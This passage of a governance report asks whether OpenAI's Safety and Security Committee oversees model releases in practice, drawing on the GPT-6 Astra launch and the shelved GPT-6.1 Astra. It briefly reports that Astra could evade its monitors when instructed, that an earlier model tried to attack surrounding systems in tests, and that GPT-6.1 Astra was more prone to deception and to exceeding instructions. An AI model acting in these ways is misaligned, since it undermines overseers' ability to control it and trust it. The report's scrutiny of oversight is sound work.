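After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training of new models for two weeks and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. An independent board might well have insisted on these measures despite the expense. But OpenAI has not said that its directors did, and managers frightened by the break-in could have made the same decisions on their own.

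On 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model had no part in the break-in, but it was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

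The SSC presumably cleared the release, since managers are supposed to brief it on major models and it had the power to stop this one. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in that statement or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC voted, set conditions or raised no objection.

The directors had reason to ask about monitoring, one of the main improvements OpenAI had made since July, because OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI responded that Astra was also less likely to misbehave. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in such tests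 does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. If the SSC had insisted on that caution before the launch, that would have been a small but useful sign of independence.

The committee could also have demanded new written rules first. OpenAI had said in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, that it would update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI rated Astra Critical without making that update.

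Kolter's tie to Gray Swan mattered here because Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on some of the system card's tests of how well Astra resists attack. Christiano had not yet joined the SSC, so if Kolter stepped aside while the committee considered those tests, only three members remained, all of them Group directors and none an AI researcher. OpenAI has not said whether he stepped aside.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

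On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

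This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety, and the company deserves credit for it. It is much weaker evidence about the board, because a manager gave the public explanation and OpenAI does not appear to have said what the SSC did. Managers may have dropped the model on their own judgment, or because they expected the committee to refuse it. An expected refusal would be a sign of a strong committee, even though it never had to vote.

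### Part-time directors without known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors with no publicly known staff of their own. Partly for that reason, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to give the charity the staff and resources it needs. The agreement governing this support is not public.

OpenAI's account is more reassuring. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at the company, Lopatto and Field reported. When OpenAI created the SSC, it said it would also consult outside experts, including former cybersecurity officials. OpenAI may also have assigned people to the committee without announcing it.

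But the 200 employees work for the company the committee supervises, and they produce much of the evidence it is supposed to check. If each of the committee's five members spent ten hours a week on its work, a generous guess for people with other jobs, their combined 50 hours would be little more than one full-time employee works. They could read summaries and ask good questions, but they could not rerun a test or search the company's incident reports for something managers had missed.

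Managers can also reorganise the safety staff. In May, Kolter listed the Preparedness team among OpenAI's safety groups. The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dissolved that team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. A committee that relies on such teams should at least have a say before management closes one. It is not publicly known whether the SSC had a say in this case.

### Scores for written frameworks

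Someone checking OpenAI's board may want to compare its oversight with that of other developers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Board-level oversight is one of six risk governance topics, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency.

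The median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each governance criterion would score 75%, which shows that much stronger commitments are possible. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the policies leave developers a lot of discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

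These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. A developer could write an excellent policy and ignore it, or have a tough safety committee that its policy barely mentions. OpenAI's policy is a particularly poor guide to the SSC. The version in force when the study came out dated from April 2025, six months before the restructuring, and did not include the committee's power under the 2025 agreements to require safety measures. The study can identify promises that OpenAI has not made, but it cannot show whether the company's directors have ever opposed management.

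### Records to request

An attorney general can ask to see the SSC's records in confidence, so they can be reviewed without making any security secrets public. Other people may find it harder to see company records. For example, Congressman Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents and complained that it had not released them.

Board minutes are a good start, but people often write them with a future lawsuit in mind, so a reviewer should compare them with the messages that managers and directors sent at the time.

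| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The board resolution and contract that define the SSC's powers | Which decisions it covers, and whether it can give orders |
| A list of every model it reviewed, with planned and actual release dates | How often it intervened and how long the delays lasted |
| Managers' messages and cost estimates for each delay | Whether they would have delayed anyway, and what they gave up |
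| Minutes showing votes and recusals | Who dissented, and whether Kolter stepped aside on Gray Swan's work |
| Incident reports from May to July 2026, with the date each reached the SSC | What the committee knew before the break-in |
| Contracts with outside investigators, and their unedited reports | Who chose them, what they could examine and what OpenAI removed |
| Papers on the August training restart, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the SSC decided, set conditions or heard about it afterwards |
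| The SSC's budget, staff list and members' hours | Whether it can check what managers tell it |

A reporter who can get only one of these should ask for the list of models. It doesn't have to include technical secrets, and OpenAI would struggle to justify keeping it from the public.
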